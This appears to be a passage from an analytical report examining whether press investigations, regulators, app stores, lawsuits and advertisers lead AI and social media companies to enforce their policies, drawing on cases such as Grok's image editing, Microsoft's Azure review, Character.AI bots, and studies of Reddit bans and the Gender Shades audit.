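OpenAI's first known action against a political campaign tool also followed a news story. In January 2024 a group supporting Dean Phillips, a Democratic candidate for president, hired the start-up Delphi to build Dean.Bot, which used ChatGPT to imitate his voice and talk to voters. OpenAI's rules prohibited campaigning and impersonation without consent. The Washington Post asked the group about these rules and published an article that mentioned them. OpenAI suspended Delphi's account late that Friday, four days before the New Hampshire primary.

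The Post reported that the suspension was a response to its article. In a statement to the news channel NY1, OpenAI said only that the developer had been "knowingly violating" its policies. Delphi said it had misread the rules. On the dates alone this is grade 3, but the Post's questions had an effect before OpenAI acted. One of the group's founders said that after the paper contacted him, he asked Delphi to replace ChatGPT with open-source software. A reporter can apparently get a customer to start complying without any enforcement action, and that change would not appear in any statistics.

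### When the company has promised not to look

The best evidence for this view is a case in which outsiders could see more than the company could. SecurityWeek recounts that in February 2025 the Associated Press reported on the Israeli military's heavy use of Microsoft's cloud storage and AI translation during the war in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm, then announced in May that it had found no evidence of a breach of its terms.

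On August 6 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft's terms prohibit that use. Nine days later the company opened a new review, saying the article raised "additional and precise allegations". In September it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

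In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft president Brad Smith explained the decision to employees. He thanked the Guardian and said that its sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Microsoft does not open customers' files in this kind of investigation, so its reviewers had worked from billing records, emails and other business documents. Employee protests may also have influenced how far Microsoft went, but Smith's statement is about as clear an admission as a company is likely to make that press reporting led it to act.

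The Microsoft case also complicates the argument that only the company can detect misuse when use is private. Microsoft had agreed by contract not to read the material, but the Guardian had sources who knew what was in it. Any AI developer that promises not to inspect its business customers' data is similarly limited in what it can detect, though few of those customers will have employees who talk to newspapers.

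### Cases from 2026

In January 2026 the Guardian showed Google that its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above search results, gave misleading normal ranges for liver blood tests. A person with serious liver disease could have concluded that they were healthy. Gregory's *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (2026) reported that Google had removed the summaries, and Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that they were gone for two of the searches. Google does not comment on individual removals, but it told reporters that it acts when a summary lacks context or falls short of its policies. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* notes, however, that slightly reworded versions of the same questions could still produce a summary.

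In June, WIRED revealed that the app for Meta's smart glasses, installed on more than 50 million phones, contained code for an unreleased face-recognition system. According to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026), the version Meta published on the day of the article had the code, but the next day's version did not. Stone called the feature purely exploratory and said Meta had made no final decision about it. The system had never been switched on, so Meta was withdrawing a plan more than enforcing a rule. Still, the two versions date the change to within a day, which is unusually precise for a grade 3 case.

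The most recent case involves a retailer, Amazon. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tests toys every year. Its work in 2025 led OpenAI to cut off FoloToy, the maker of a talking teddy bear, and its 2026 report found AI toys that gave sexually explicit information or dangerous advice. On November 23 the campaign group Fairplay and more than 150 other organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling children's AI chatbot toys. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Amazon removed toys from at least eight brands within ten days. Amazon said that brands must get its approval before selling AI toys and meet extra safety requirements.

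The dates fit the campaigners' account, but Amazon could also have been responding to new state laws. California had passed a moratorium on such toys that takes effect in January 2027, and New York's governor signed a similar law the day after the letter. The brands Amazon removed included Miko, which says the PIRG report named it as the platform with the most consistent safeguards, and this counts against the idea that Amazon was acting on PIRG's test results. Removing the whole category was what the letter asked for, and also what the new laws would soon require in two of the largest states. But eBay received the same letter and faces the same laws, and Fairplay said eBay had not yet followed Amazon.

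Some reversals in 2026 involved no particular inquiry. According to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026), Meta launched a feature on July 7 that let people generate images from public Instagram accounts, then dropped it within days after criticism from users and a Hollywood union. Klonick described this same combination of a crowd, some prominent people and press coverage of their complaints.

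Outside tips can also come from other companies. OpenAI says in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) that it began investigating a Cambodian fraud ring "following a lead from our peers at WhatsApp". The scammers' conversations with ChatGPT were private, so a journalist would have had little chance of finding them, but WhatsApp could notice the ring on its own platform.

### The cases side by side

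The table lists the cases by date. "2 or 3" means that the company acted after an outsider raised the problem, but it is unclear whether the company acted before or after publication.

| Case | Who raised it | What the company did, and when | The company's explanation | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Dean.Bot, January 2024 | Washington Post | Suspended the developer after the article | Developer "knowingly" broke the rules | 3 |
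| OpenAI, GPT Store, 2024 | Gizmodo | Removed GPTs after receiving a list, before the article | Removes violations "as we see them" (to another outlet) | 2 |
| Character.AI, school shooters and others, October 2024 | Gazetteer SF | Removed bots within about a day of the article | Moderates proactively and after user reports | 3 |
| Meta, celebrity voices, April 2025 | Wall Street Journal | Curbed explicit audio during the reporting | Tests were "manufactured", but it took new measures | 2, close to 1 |
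| Meta, AI Studio, April 2025 | Wall Street Journal | Blocked minors by the third day after the article | No immediate reply | 3 |
| Meta, chatbot guidelines, August 2025 | Reuters | Removed passages after the questions | Passages were "erroneous" | 1 |
| Meta, celebrity bots, August 2025 | Reuters | Deleted about a dozen shortly before the article | Declined to comment on the removals | 2 |
| Microsoft, Israeli military unit, September 2025 | Guardian | Disabled services seven weeks after the article | Credited the Guardian | 1 |
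| Character.AI, Epstein and others, autumn 2025 | Bureau of Investigative Journalism | Removed several flagged bots | None on the removals | 2 or 3 |
| OpenAI, GPT Store, by June 2026 | Academic researchers | Removed some GPTs | None on the removals | 2 or 3 |
| Google, liver tests, January 2026 | Guardian | Removed summaries for the flagged searches | Does not discuss individual removals | 2 or 3 |
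| Meta, teenagers' access, January 2026 | Reuters and others | Announced a pause five months after the article | Preparing a version with parental controls | 3, weak |
| Meta, face recognition, June 2026 | WIRED | Removed code the day after the article | Feature was exploratory | 3 |
| Amazon, AI toys, by December 2026 | PIRG, Fairplay and others | Removed toys within ten days of the letter | Brands need prior approval | 3 |

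Only two of the fourteen cases reach grade 1. This makes the evidence look weaker than it is, because the doubt in a grade 3 case is often about which outsider prompted the action. Character.AI deleted bots of half a dozen unrelated people about a day after an article named them. A moderator may have acted on a report from an angry reader, but that reader was also outside the company and had presumably read the article. The more closely a removal matches a published list, the less likely it is that an internal sweep happened to pick the same names. Meta's pause for teenagers and Amazon's delisting match no published list, and the law is a serious alternative explanation for both.

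No case falls in grade 4, where the company says it had already acted. Such cases surely exist, but they are less likely to be reported because a problem the company has already dealt with makes a much weaker story.

### Inquiries that led to nothing

The same selective reporting hides failed inquiries. An inquiry that gets a chatbot deleted can become a headline, but one that gets no answer usually becomes a line near the end of an article, if the article runs at all. Suppose reporters send 100 inquiries and 30 lead to action. If they write up 27 of the 30 successes but only 14 of the 70 failures, a reader will see 41 cases and conclude that inquiries work about two-thirds of the time, when the true rate is 30%.

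Exposure sometimes fails to bring action, often in the same cases that are cited as successes. 404 Media sent Meta questions about AI Studio bots that invented licence numbers and posed as qualified therapists. A spokesperson refused to answer several of the questions, and AI Studio stayed open to adults. While reporting on Meta's celebrity bots, Reuters also found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, would produce pictures of celebrities in their underwear, and xAI did not respond. In early 2026 Gadget Review's *Character.AI Hosts Jeffrey Epstein Island Roleplay RPG Scenarios* found Epstein-themed characters still on the service months after the Bureau had flagged others, and Character.AI did not reply.

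In 2024, reporters pointed out that OpenAI's GPT store was full of "AI girlfriends", although the company's rules prohibited GPTs built for romantic companionship. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Failing to Destroy Contraband AI Girlfriends Flooding GPT Store*, found them still there after the coverage. OpenAI told her that it removes violations "as we see them".

One difference between these inquiries and the successful ones seems to be how specific they were. OpenAI removed GPTs after Gizmodo sent it a list, but the stories about AI girlfriends described a whole genre, which survived. Google removed summaries for the searches it was shown but not for reworded versions of them. Microsoft said that precise allegations made it look again. There are too few cases to be confident about this, and Amazon is an exception, since it cleared out a category. But if the pattern holds, an inquiry mostly gets the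 items it names removed, and journalists would have to keep finding new examples indefinitely.

The case histories cannot give a success rate because nobody knows how many inquiries went unanswered. They also miss inquiries that prompted a company to act but never led to a published story. Vice's reporters described companies that deleted the reporters' examples and never replied, and an editor may well drop a story whose subject has disappeared.

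### Which actions matter

Even if outsiders triggered every case in the table, the claim that they drive the actions that matter requires a way to decide which actions matter. Otherwise, the argument risks being circular. A removal may seem important because a newspaper covered it, and then be counted as evidence that newspapers cause the important removals.

The number of people affected doesn't depend on the coverage, and it varies widely between cases. The Meta employee's bots had more than 10 million interactions. "Bestie Epstein" had about 3,000 chats, which is very few for a service with millions of characters, though the harm to any child among those users could still be severe.

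This view holds up less well when actions are judged by severity, because companies' internal systems also handle some of the worst material. Anthropic's child-safety reports, which are clearly important, come almost entirely from its own software. Journalists could not have found that material, and in most countries it would be a crime for them to look for it. So the view can't be right about serious harm in general. It is much more convincing where the company made or approved the thing that went wrong, as with Meta's guidelines and its employee's bots, or where the company had chosen not to look, as with Microsoft.

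Meta's complaint about "manufactured" tests raises a fair question about frequency. A reporter who spends weeks trying to get a chatbot to misbehave shows that it can happen, but not how often it happens to ordinary users. Reuters found that the celebrity bots routinely made sexual advances in its tests, and the visible chat counts prove that real people were using the forbidden characters on Character.AI, but neither gives a rate. Meta's conversation logs would show how many teenagers had such conversations, but reporters don't have access to them.

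## The view that exposure works only with law or money behind it

A newspaper can embarrass a company, but it can't fine the company, sue it or remove its app from a store. People who hold the third view think this limits what a story can achieve on its own. In their view, a company acts when coverage makes it likely that a regulator, court, app store, advertiser or rights holder will step in.

Many of the cases already described fit this view about as well as the second view, because coverage and legal risk tend to rise together. To tell the two views apart, it helps to know the order of events and how far the company's fix went. Two episodes involving xAI's chatbot, Grok, provide some evidence on both. Grok has its own account on X, which Elon Musk also owns, and users can publicly ask it there for an answer or a picture.

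### Grok's antisemitic posts

In July 2025, Grok posted several antisemitic comments on X and appeared to praise Hitler. Associated Press' *Musk's AI company scrubs posts after Grok chatbot makes comments praising Hitler* (2025) quotes a statement from early on July 9, in which xAI said it was removing the posts and that "since being made aware of the content" it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it. xAI came close to admitting that outsiders noticed the posts first, although it thanked X's users and did not mention the press.

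On the same day, a Turkish court ordered a ban on Grok, and Poland's digital minister said he would report it to the European Commission for a possible fine. But the court and the minister were objecting to vulgar remarks about politicians and other public figures in their countries, so neither action explains well why xAI deleted posts about Hitler. The simpler explanation is that the posts were public and disgraceful, and xAI had almost nothing to lose by deleting them.

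### Grok's image editing

The second episode involved a feature that xAI had promoted. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites an analysis that found as many as 6,700 sexualised images an hour over 24 hours. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 tweets that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. According to Computer Weekly, it found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of its sample. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

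The first press reports changed little. On January 2, Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported that xAI had said nothing for days. According to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), X then used its safety account to put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

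Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain how it was protecting users. According to Kotaku, WIRED reported on January 7 that Grok's website and app would produce far more explicit images than Grok's account on X. X's first restriction limited the account's image editing to paying customers. Horvath, writing for NBC News, says the restriction followed "a wave of blowback from users and regulators".

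On January 12 Ofcom opened a formal investigation. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw their services. By the middle of the month, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. X announced its main restriction on January 14, according to a Futurism timeline. That was about two weeks after the first press reports, nine days after Ofcom's first contact and two days after the formal investigation began.

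This order of events fits the third view, but the coverage also grew throughout those two weeks. A company that cared only about its reputation might therefore have resisted at first and given in at the same point.

The restriction had two parts. Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. Grok would also stop generating new images of real people in bikinis or similar clothing, but only in places where such images are illegal. Embarrassment doesn't easily explain the second part, since a picture made in a country without such a law is just as humiliating. But the first part went further than the law required in many countries, so legal risk doesn't explain everything either.

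X's restriction also left much of Grok unchanged. On January 15, reporters found that the standalone app and website still generated photorealistic nude images of real people, including in the UK. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom could not investigate the standalone service for producing illegal images because the UK's Online Safety Act did not cover images made that way. So within weeks of the first reports, Musk's companies had restricted the service that Ofcom could investigate, but the standalone service was still producing worse material.

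Apple did have power over the standalone Grok app. It told US senators in a letter that it had approached the developers of both X and Grok after hearing complaints and seeing the scandal in the news, according to Feedbagel's *Apple Threatened to Remove Grok AI App*. MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026), which quotes more of the letter, reports that Apple decided X had "substantially resolved its violations" but the Grok app had not. Apple rejected the Grok app's update and warned that it could remove the app from the store. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that only a second submission passed.

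Apple made this threat privately in January, and the public did not learn of it until April, so the threat could not have embarrassed xAI. But xAI would have lost customers without access to the App Store. Apple's account of why it stepped in is also the clearest example of the press informing a party that then forced a change.

### Retests of the restrictions

After X announced its restrictions, nine Reuters reporters tested them. In February, Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) found that Grok still made sexualized images at times, even when the reporters warned that the people shown did not consent. Grok also edited photos after reporters told it that the subjects were abuse victims, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. However, Irish Examiner's *Grok still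 produces sexualized images* says Grok's public account was no longer producing "the same flood" of these images.

Months later, WIRED found highly sexualised deepfakes of famous women among the public creations on Grok's image service. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that xAI removed the links WIRED had found. As with OpenAI's GPT store, naming particular items got them removed, with no obvious legal step against the company in between.

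### Investigations that have not finished

X acted before Ofcom had reached any finding against it over Grok. Ofcom confirmed in its reply to a freedom of information request, *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, that it had issued no contravention notice to X or xAI. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January, but in the UK the pressure came from penalties that Ofcom might impose later.

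The investigation was still open in October. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reports that, during the investigation, Ofcom found some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it. The fault was not directly related to the press reports about Grok, so Ofcom got the correction without much help from journalists. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that X also met targets it had agreed with Ofcom for reviewing reports of suspected illegal content faster.

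The European Commission had not decided its own Grok case by December 3. Vergnolle argues that a weak outcome would damage the Digital Services Act well beyond Grok. Legal pressure should weaken if threats never lead to penalties, because companies will fear each new threat less. The Commission has already penalised X in a separate case, fining it €120 million in late 2025. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies the following July.

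Vergnolle also shows that the law achieved little before the scandal. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its service, but none of the three annual reports X had published mentioned Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". X was free to interpret its legal duty for itself, and the duty did not prevent the problem. Regulators began asking about Grok's images only after the press reports.

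### A letter from Disney

In September 2025 Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter over chatbots that users had made of Disney's characters. Disney complained of copyright infringement and damage to its brand, and cited reports that some of the bots had behaved in sexually exploitative and manipulative ways towards children. The OECD's *Disney Forces Character.AI to Remove Infringing Chatbots After Reports of Harm* collects the news coverage. Character.AI removed the Disney characters, and news outlets were reporting the removal by September 30, the day the letter became public.

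Disney's letter to Character.AI combined a safety complaint with a property claim, so it is unclear which one worked. But the removals matched the property claim. Character.AI removed characters that Disney owned, and Disney had no grounds to sue over a bot that behaved just as badly under an invented name. Similarly, in the experiment on X with AI-made nude images, only the copyright complaints got images removed.

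Copyright claims clearly put strong pressure on Character.AI, but the company had already removed its school-shooter bots within about a day of a local news story, without any complaint from a rights holder.

### What the attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission obtained

A month before Disney's letter became public, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI and social media companies including Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Character.AI and xAI. They warned, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* reports that the letter cited the Wall Street Journal's and Reuters' investigations of Meta. The attorneys general, who had the power to sue, were relying on journalists for their facts.

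The letter led to little visible change. Replika, which makes companion chatbots, replied that it shared the officials' concern and listed age checks and filters it already had. Meta had removed the worst passages from its chatbot guidelines before the letter, after Reuters asked about them. Character.AI announced that autumn that it would ban teenagers from talking to its chatbots, and Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters the following January. By then both companies also faced lawsuits and continuing press attention, so it is impossible to say how much the letter contributed. None of the other recipients seems to have credited the letter with a change.

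On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. Crowell & Moring's *Federal and State Regulators Target AI Chatbots and Intimate Imagery* (2025) notes that the Commission used its power to conduct studies, which need no specific law enforcement purpose. The orders required the companies to answer questions but not to change their products. The later restrictions at Character.AI and Meta followed these orders as well as other pressures, which makes it even harder to attribute the restrictions to any one of them.

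A lawsuit had more visible effects in a different market, websites that make fake nude images. San Francisco sued the operators of more than a dozen of these sites in August 2024, and by October 2025 several of the sites had gone offline or their operators had settled. The third view is most convincing for businesses like these, which have no good reputation to lose and may even gain customers from a news story. The attorneys general seem to have reached a similar conclusion. In August 2025 they asked payment companies to stop processing payments for AI-generated pornography and urged search engines to do more against it.

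### App stores

App stores can apply this kind of pressure to thousands of developers at once, and politicians use press reports to urge them to do so. Three senators asked Apple and Google to remove X's app during the Grok scandal. In April 2026 Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Apple about apps that make fake nude images, citing investigations by WIRED, Mashable and the New York Times in his *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026).

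The most detailed attempt to measure the effects of an app store's rules concerns social media. In *Vertical Governance of Online Speech*, McRae (2025) studied a rule Google introduced on July 27, 2022, that tightened how apps in the Play Store, its Android app store, may treat sensitive events such as conflicts and health emergencies. The rule took effect immediately, and the announcement also restated Google's position on threatening content. McRae searched for media coverage of the rule and found none, so the study comes close to separating the effect of commercial pressure from that of publicity.

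Three small platforms popular with American conservatives had different incentives under the rule. Gettr was already in the Play Store and could be removed. Truth Social, Donald Trump's platform, wanted to be admitted. Google had removed Gab in 2017, and Gab had no plans to return, so the rule gave it no new reason to change.

McRae collected more than 28 million posts from 62,000 users and used Google's Perspective software to score how threatening each post was, from 0 to 1. The study then compares three differences at once: before and after the rule, users who had been more and less threatening, and platforms that did and didn't depend on Google. In simplified form:

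Y = β (Post × Threat × Exposed) + simpler combinations of these terms + user and date effects + error

Y is the threat score of a post. Post is 1 after the rule and 0 before. Threat is the user's average score before the rule, and Exposed is 1 for Gettr and Truth Social and 0 for Gab. The main coefficient, β, measures how much more the scores of previously threatening users fell on the exposed platforms than on Gab.

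For each standard deviation increase in how threatening a user had been, scores fell by 44% of the earlier average on Gettr, relative to Gab, and by 26% on Truth Social. The drop appeared within a week and lasted until the data ended in December 2024. Brazilian users of Gettr showed nearly the same drop, so American political events probably did not cause it. McRae found no sign that users leaving Gettr took their threats to Gab.

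Google's dealings with Truth Social support this view. On August 19, 2022, Google rejected the app for inadequate moderation and reportedly sent screenshots of posts inciting violence. It approved the app in October, on condition that Truth Social keep removing such posts.

Part of the measured effect could be a statistical artefact. Someone who posted rarely before the rule might have a high average because of one or two violent posts, and their later posts would look calmer even if nobody moderated them. This drop would appear exactly at the date of the rule, because only earlier posts count towards the average. It would also appear in Brazil. Comparing with Gab removes the artefact only if it is equally large there. But McRae's sample contains about 578 earlier posts per user on Gab, 198 on Truth Social and 34 on Gettr. The averages are therefore least reliable on Gettr, where the estimated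 effect is largest.

This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the calculation gives more weight to frequent posters, whose averages are more reliable. The scores of the most threatening users also kept falling for about another month, which chance wouldn't produce. Researchers could check by pretending that the rule arrived some months earlier, recalculating everyone's average from the posts before that date, and seeing whether a drop still appears.

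McRae also had no access to the platforms' moderation records, so the study can't fully separate posts that moderators removed from posts that users chose not to write. It covers text on three unusual platforms, which is very different from an AI developer deciding whether to retrain a model. Google's rule also seems to have reduced lawful speech as well as threats. Users who had often discussed the January 6 attack on the US Capitol or claimed election fraud posted less about those subjects, though most of what they said was lawful. Platforms have good reason to remove too much if they fear being dropped from an app store.

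### Advertisers

Advertisers have had a similar effect on larger platforms. *Empire and the megamachine* (Hill, 2019) compares two controversies from 2017. In one, major brands found their advertisements next to violent or offensive videos, mostly on YouTube, and several stopped advertising on social media for months. In the other, US senators questioned social media companies about Russian disinformation. The companies got at least 85% of their earnings from advertisers, and Hill concludes that they dealt efficiently with advertisers' concerns, while elected representatives took a "comparatively slow road".

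This is one of the few comparisons of parties with different kinds of power over the same companies in the same year, but the problems were different too. Keeping an advertisement away from an offensive video is probably easier than finding foreign agents who pretend to be Americans. YouTube's response to the boycott also made it harder for creators to earn money from educational and LGBTQ videos.

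Advertisers have less influence over an AI developer that earns most of its money from subscriptions and business customers. Large business customers could apply similar pressure if they were willing to leave over a safety failure.

### Equal coverage, unequal exposure

The best test of this view would compare companies that receive the same coverage but face different legal or commercial risks. Suppose a newspaper tests ten chatbots with the same prompts and publishes all the failures on the same day, and a regulator can fine only five of the developers. Those five should fix their products at a much higher rate than the others if pressure is necessary, and at about the same rate if publicity is enough.

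Ten companies would be too few to settle the question. If four of the first five fixed the problem and only one of the second five did, chance alone would still produce a gap at least that large in the predicted direction about one time in ten. A convincing study would need several such tests, and nobody seems to have done one.

Among the AI cases, Grok in January 2026 comes closest to this comparison. The account on X and the standalone app used the same company's technology and were part of the same scandal, but Ofcom had power over only the account. The coverage was not really equal, though. Pictures on X appeared in public, often in reply to the victim, while those on the app were mostly private. X may have fixed the account first because more people could see what it was doing.

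Amazon and eBay received the same letter about AI toys. They are closer to equal in the amount of coverage they received and the law that applies to them, so neither factor explains why Amazon acted first.

The word "only" in the third view is probably too strong. xAI deleted Grok's antisemitic posts, OpenAI removed the GPTs on Gizmodo's list, and Google withdrew its summaries of liver tests, all without an obvious threat from anyone who could compel them. These fixes required the companies to give up little. Restricting Grok's image editing meant giving up a feature that xAI was selling, and the company held out until regulators and Apple became involved. The cases better fit a weaker version of the view, that legal or financial pressure matters most when a fix requires a company to give up something valuable.

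Even that version is hard to disprove, because a large AI company nearly always has a lawsuit or investigation to worry about. When Meta changed its chatbot guidelines after Reuters asked about them, no regulator had yet acted on the story, but a defender of this view can say that Meta's lawyers expected one to. To make the claim testable, its supporters would have to name the party they expect to act, and what that party could do to the company, before they know how the company responds.

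## Whether coverage causes companies to act

Case histories can't show how often coverage makes a difference, because they mostly leave out the coverage that companies ignored and the removals that no reporter prompted. A better study would start with a list of companies, rules or online communities, some in the news and some not, and check where action followed. Action should be much more common among those in the news if coverage prompts the most important enforcement, but only slightly more common if companies' internal detection prompts nearly all of it.

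Nobody seems to have tested whether coverage causes AI developers to enforce their usage policies. The closest studies are of social media platforms and facial analysis software. Research on AI incidents mostly starts from news reports, which limits what it can prove.

### Bad press and rewritten rules

One group of researchers tested whether Facebook, Twitter and YouTube rewrite their rules after bad press. They collected 19,560 articles with one of the platforms in the headline, published by 26 American and British news outlets between 2005 and 2021. Software classified about a third of these as negative. They also collected 252 substantial changes to the platforms' terms of service, privacy policies and community guidelines from an archive of those documents. Half were Facebook's.

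To connect the two, they used recurrent-event survival analysis. Medical researchers use survival analysis to study how long patients live after a diagnosis and what shortens or lengthens that time. In this study, the event is a policy change instead of a death. A platform can change its policies many times, so the clock returns to zero after each change, and so does the tally of negative coverage. The model estimates the hazard, which is the rate at which changes occur among platforms that have gone equally long without one. In simplified form:

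hazard = baseline hazard × 1.06ᴺ × other factors

N is the negative coverage that has built up since the last policy change. Each additional unit raises the hazard of another change by 6%, so ten units would raise it by about 79% if the effect compounds as it does in the model. The researchers lagged the coverage by a week to give the companies time to respond. They found no sign that policy changes caused bad press over the following four weeks.

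News about regulatory action against a platform was associated with fewer policy changes, with the hazard of a change falling by 13% per unit. This result fits less well with the view that exposure works only when backed by law or money. But it measures how much the press wrote about regulators, not how much the company had to fear from them. A company under investigation may also be reluctant to rewrite documents that its lawyers are defending.

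The study covered only three companies, so one unusual company could skew the result. Facebook received most of the negative coverage and also changed its policies most often, perhaps for unrelated reasons. The effect of bad press was strongest in the first three months after a change and turned negative after about 32 weeks, so the 6% is an average over periods with very different effects. Coverage that criticised a platform's policies had no stronger effect than negative coverage in general, which is odd if companies were fixing the rules that journalists complained about. The researchers didn't examine what each change said, so a new privacy clause that followed a scandal about violent videos would count as a response to the scandal.

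Changing a policy's text is also different from enforcing it. Character.AI's terms already prohibited its school-shooter bots, so the company deleted them without changing the terms. Meta changed a rule when it cut the passages on "romantic or sensual" chats from its chatbot guidelines, but the edit alone did not stop any chatbot from having such a conversation. A company under pressure can announce a stricter policy and then enforce it no better than the old one. A study testing the three views therefore has to count bans and removals.

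### Bans on Reddit

One study counts them for Reddit, a social media company whose site consists of thousands of user-run forums called subreddits. Reddit's staff can ban a subreddit or restrict access to it, which is called quarantining. For years, Reddit tolerated a subreddit of provocative pictures of minors. CNN criticised the subreddit on air in September 2011, and Reddit banned it the following month but left similar subreddits alone.

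Habib and Nithyanand (2021), in *Reddit and the Fourth Estate*, tested whether this was typical. They identified 120 subreddits that Reddit had banned or quarantined between January 2015 and April 2020 for breaking its rule against hate and harassment. They matched each one with a subreddit that Reddit had left alone but that had the same share of abusive posts and comments, according to Google's Perspective software. That share averaged 24% in both groups.

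The sanctioned subreddits had received 463 negative mentions in major US news outlets before Reddit acted, compared with 31 for the equally toxic subreddits that Reddit did not sanction. They also averaged 5.6, against 1.9, on the study's measure of media pressure, which is the negative share of a subreddit's coverage adjusted for the amount of coverage.

But only 43 of the 120 sanctioned subreddits (36%) had any negative coverage beforehand in the outlets studied. That may be an undercount, because Habib and Nithyanand stopped counting articles the month before each ban to avoid including stories about the ban itself. This would leave out any subreddit that Reddit banned within days of its first negative article, and in most of the AI cases the company acted that quickly.

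Even so, about a third is far more than the fraction of a percent in platforms' transparency reports, probably because the sources count different things. Deleting a post is routine, and software does most of it. Banning an entire community is a rare decision that somebody senior has to make and defend, and bad press seems much more likely to play a part in it. Withdrawing an AI product or cutting off a large customer looks more like banning a subreddit than deleting a post.

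The study's strongest claim rests on mediation analysis, which estimates whether one thing affects another directly or through a third. In the first model, each unit of toxicity raised the odds of a sanction by 8% directly and by 19% through media pressure. When the second model added complaints from Reddit users, measured as the share of comments about a subreddit that were negative, the direct effect was no longer statistically significant. The strongest path ran from toxicity to users' complaints, to press coverage, to a sanction. On this reading, reporters were often repeating what users had already said, and Reddit seldom acted on toxicity that nobody had complained about.

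Habib and Nithyanand's study is observational, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that these sanctions occur because of media and user pressure. Two subreddits can both be 24% toxic when one is full of crude insults and the other organises harassment of real people. Journalists would write about the second, and Reddit would ban it even without the coverage. Coverage also attracted new contributors. In 28 of the 43 subreddits, their number grew significantly after the first article, and average growth across the group was 439%. A ban that followed could have been a response to the new contributors rather than to the article that attracted them.

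The study also can't separate fear of publicity from fear of losing money. Reddit earned most of its revenue from advertising, so a critical article might have mattered to the company only because advertisers would read it.

### Companies named in an audit and companies left out

An older study in the AI industry compares companies that researchers exposed with companies they did not. In the Gender Shades audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses whether a face is male or female. In May 2017, all three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the results privately to the three companies in December, and the New York Times covered the audit in February 2018.

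In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the original audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in the audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
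| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three companies named in the audit had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft and IBM both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, which is close to grade 1 evidence. Kairos, which the audit had not named, knew about the problem because it had followed the audit closely and responded to it in public, but it still had a larger gap than any of the named companies.

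The main weakness is that nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their gaps may have been shrinking just as quickly from a worse starting point. The researchers also chose the companies deliberately, and five are too few for the differences between them to average out. The improvements went mainly to the group the audit had highlighted, but this does not show that the audit caused them, because lighter-skinned men had hardly any errors left to remove.

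The audit got results without a fine or a court order. This fits the weaker version of the third view, because the companies gave up very little and their products became more accurate overall, which their customers would have wanted anyway.

Later research suggests that the outcome of Gender Shades, which researchers remember partly because it worked, was unusual. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reviewed 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaign groups, regulators and others. They looked for consequences such as product recalls, redesigns, changes to company policy and new regulation, and found them "fairly uncommon".

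### What happens after a reported incident

Several groups maintain public databases of harm involving AI, which they compile mainly from news reports. These databases are much larger than any collection of case studies, and researchers have used them to study what companies do after an incident.

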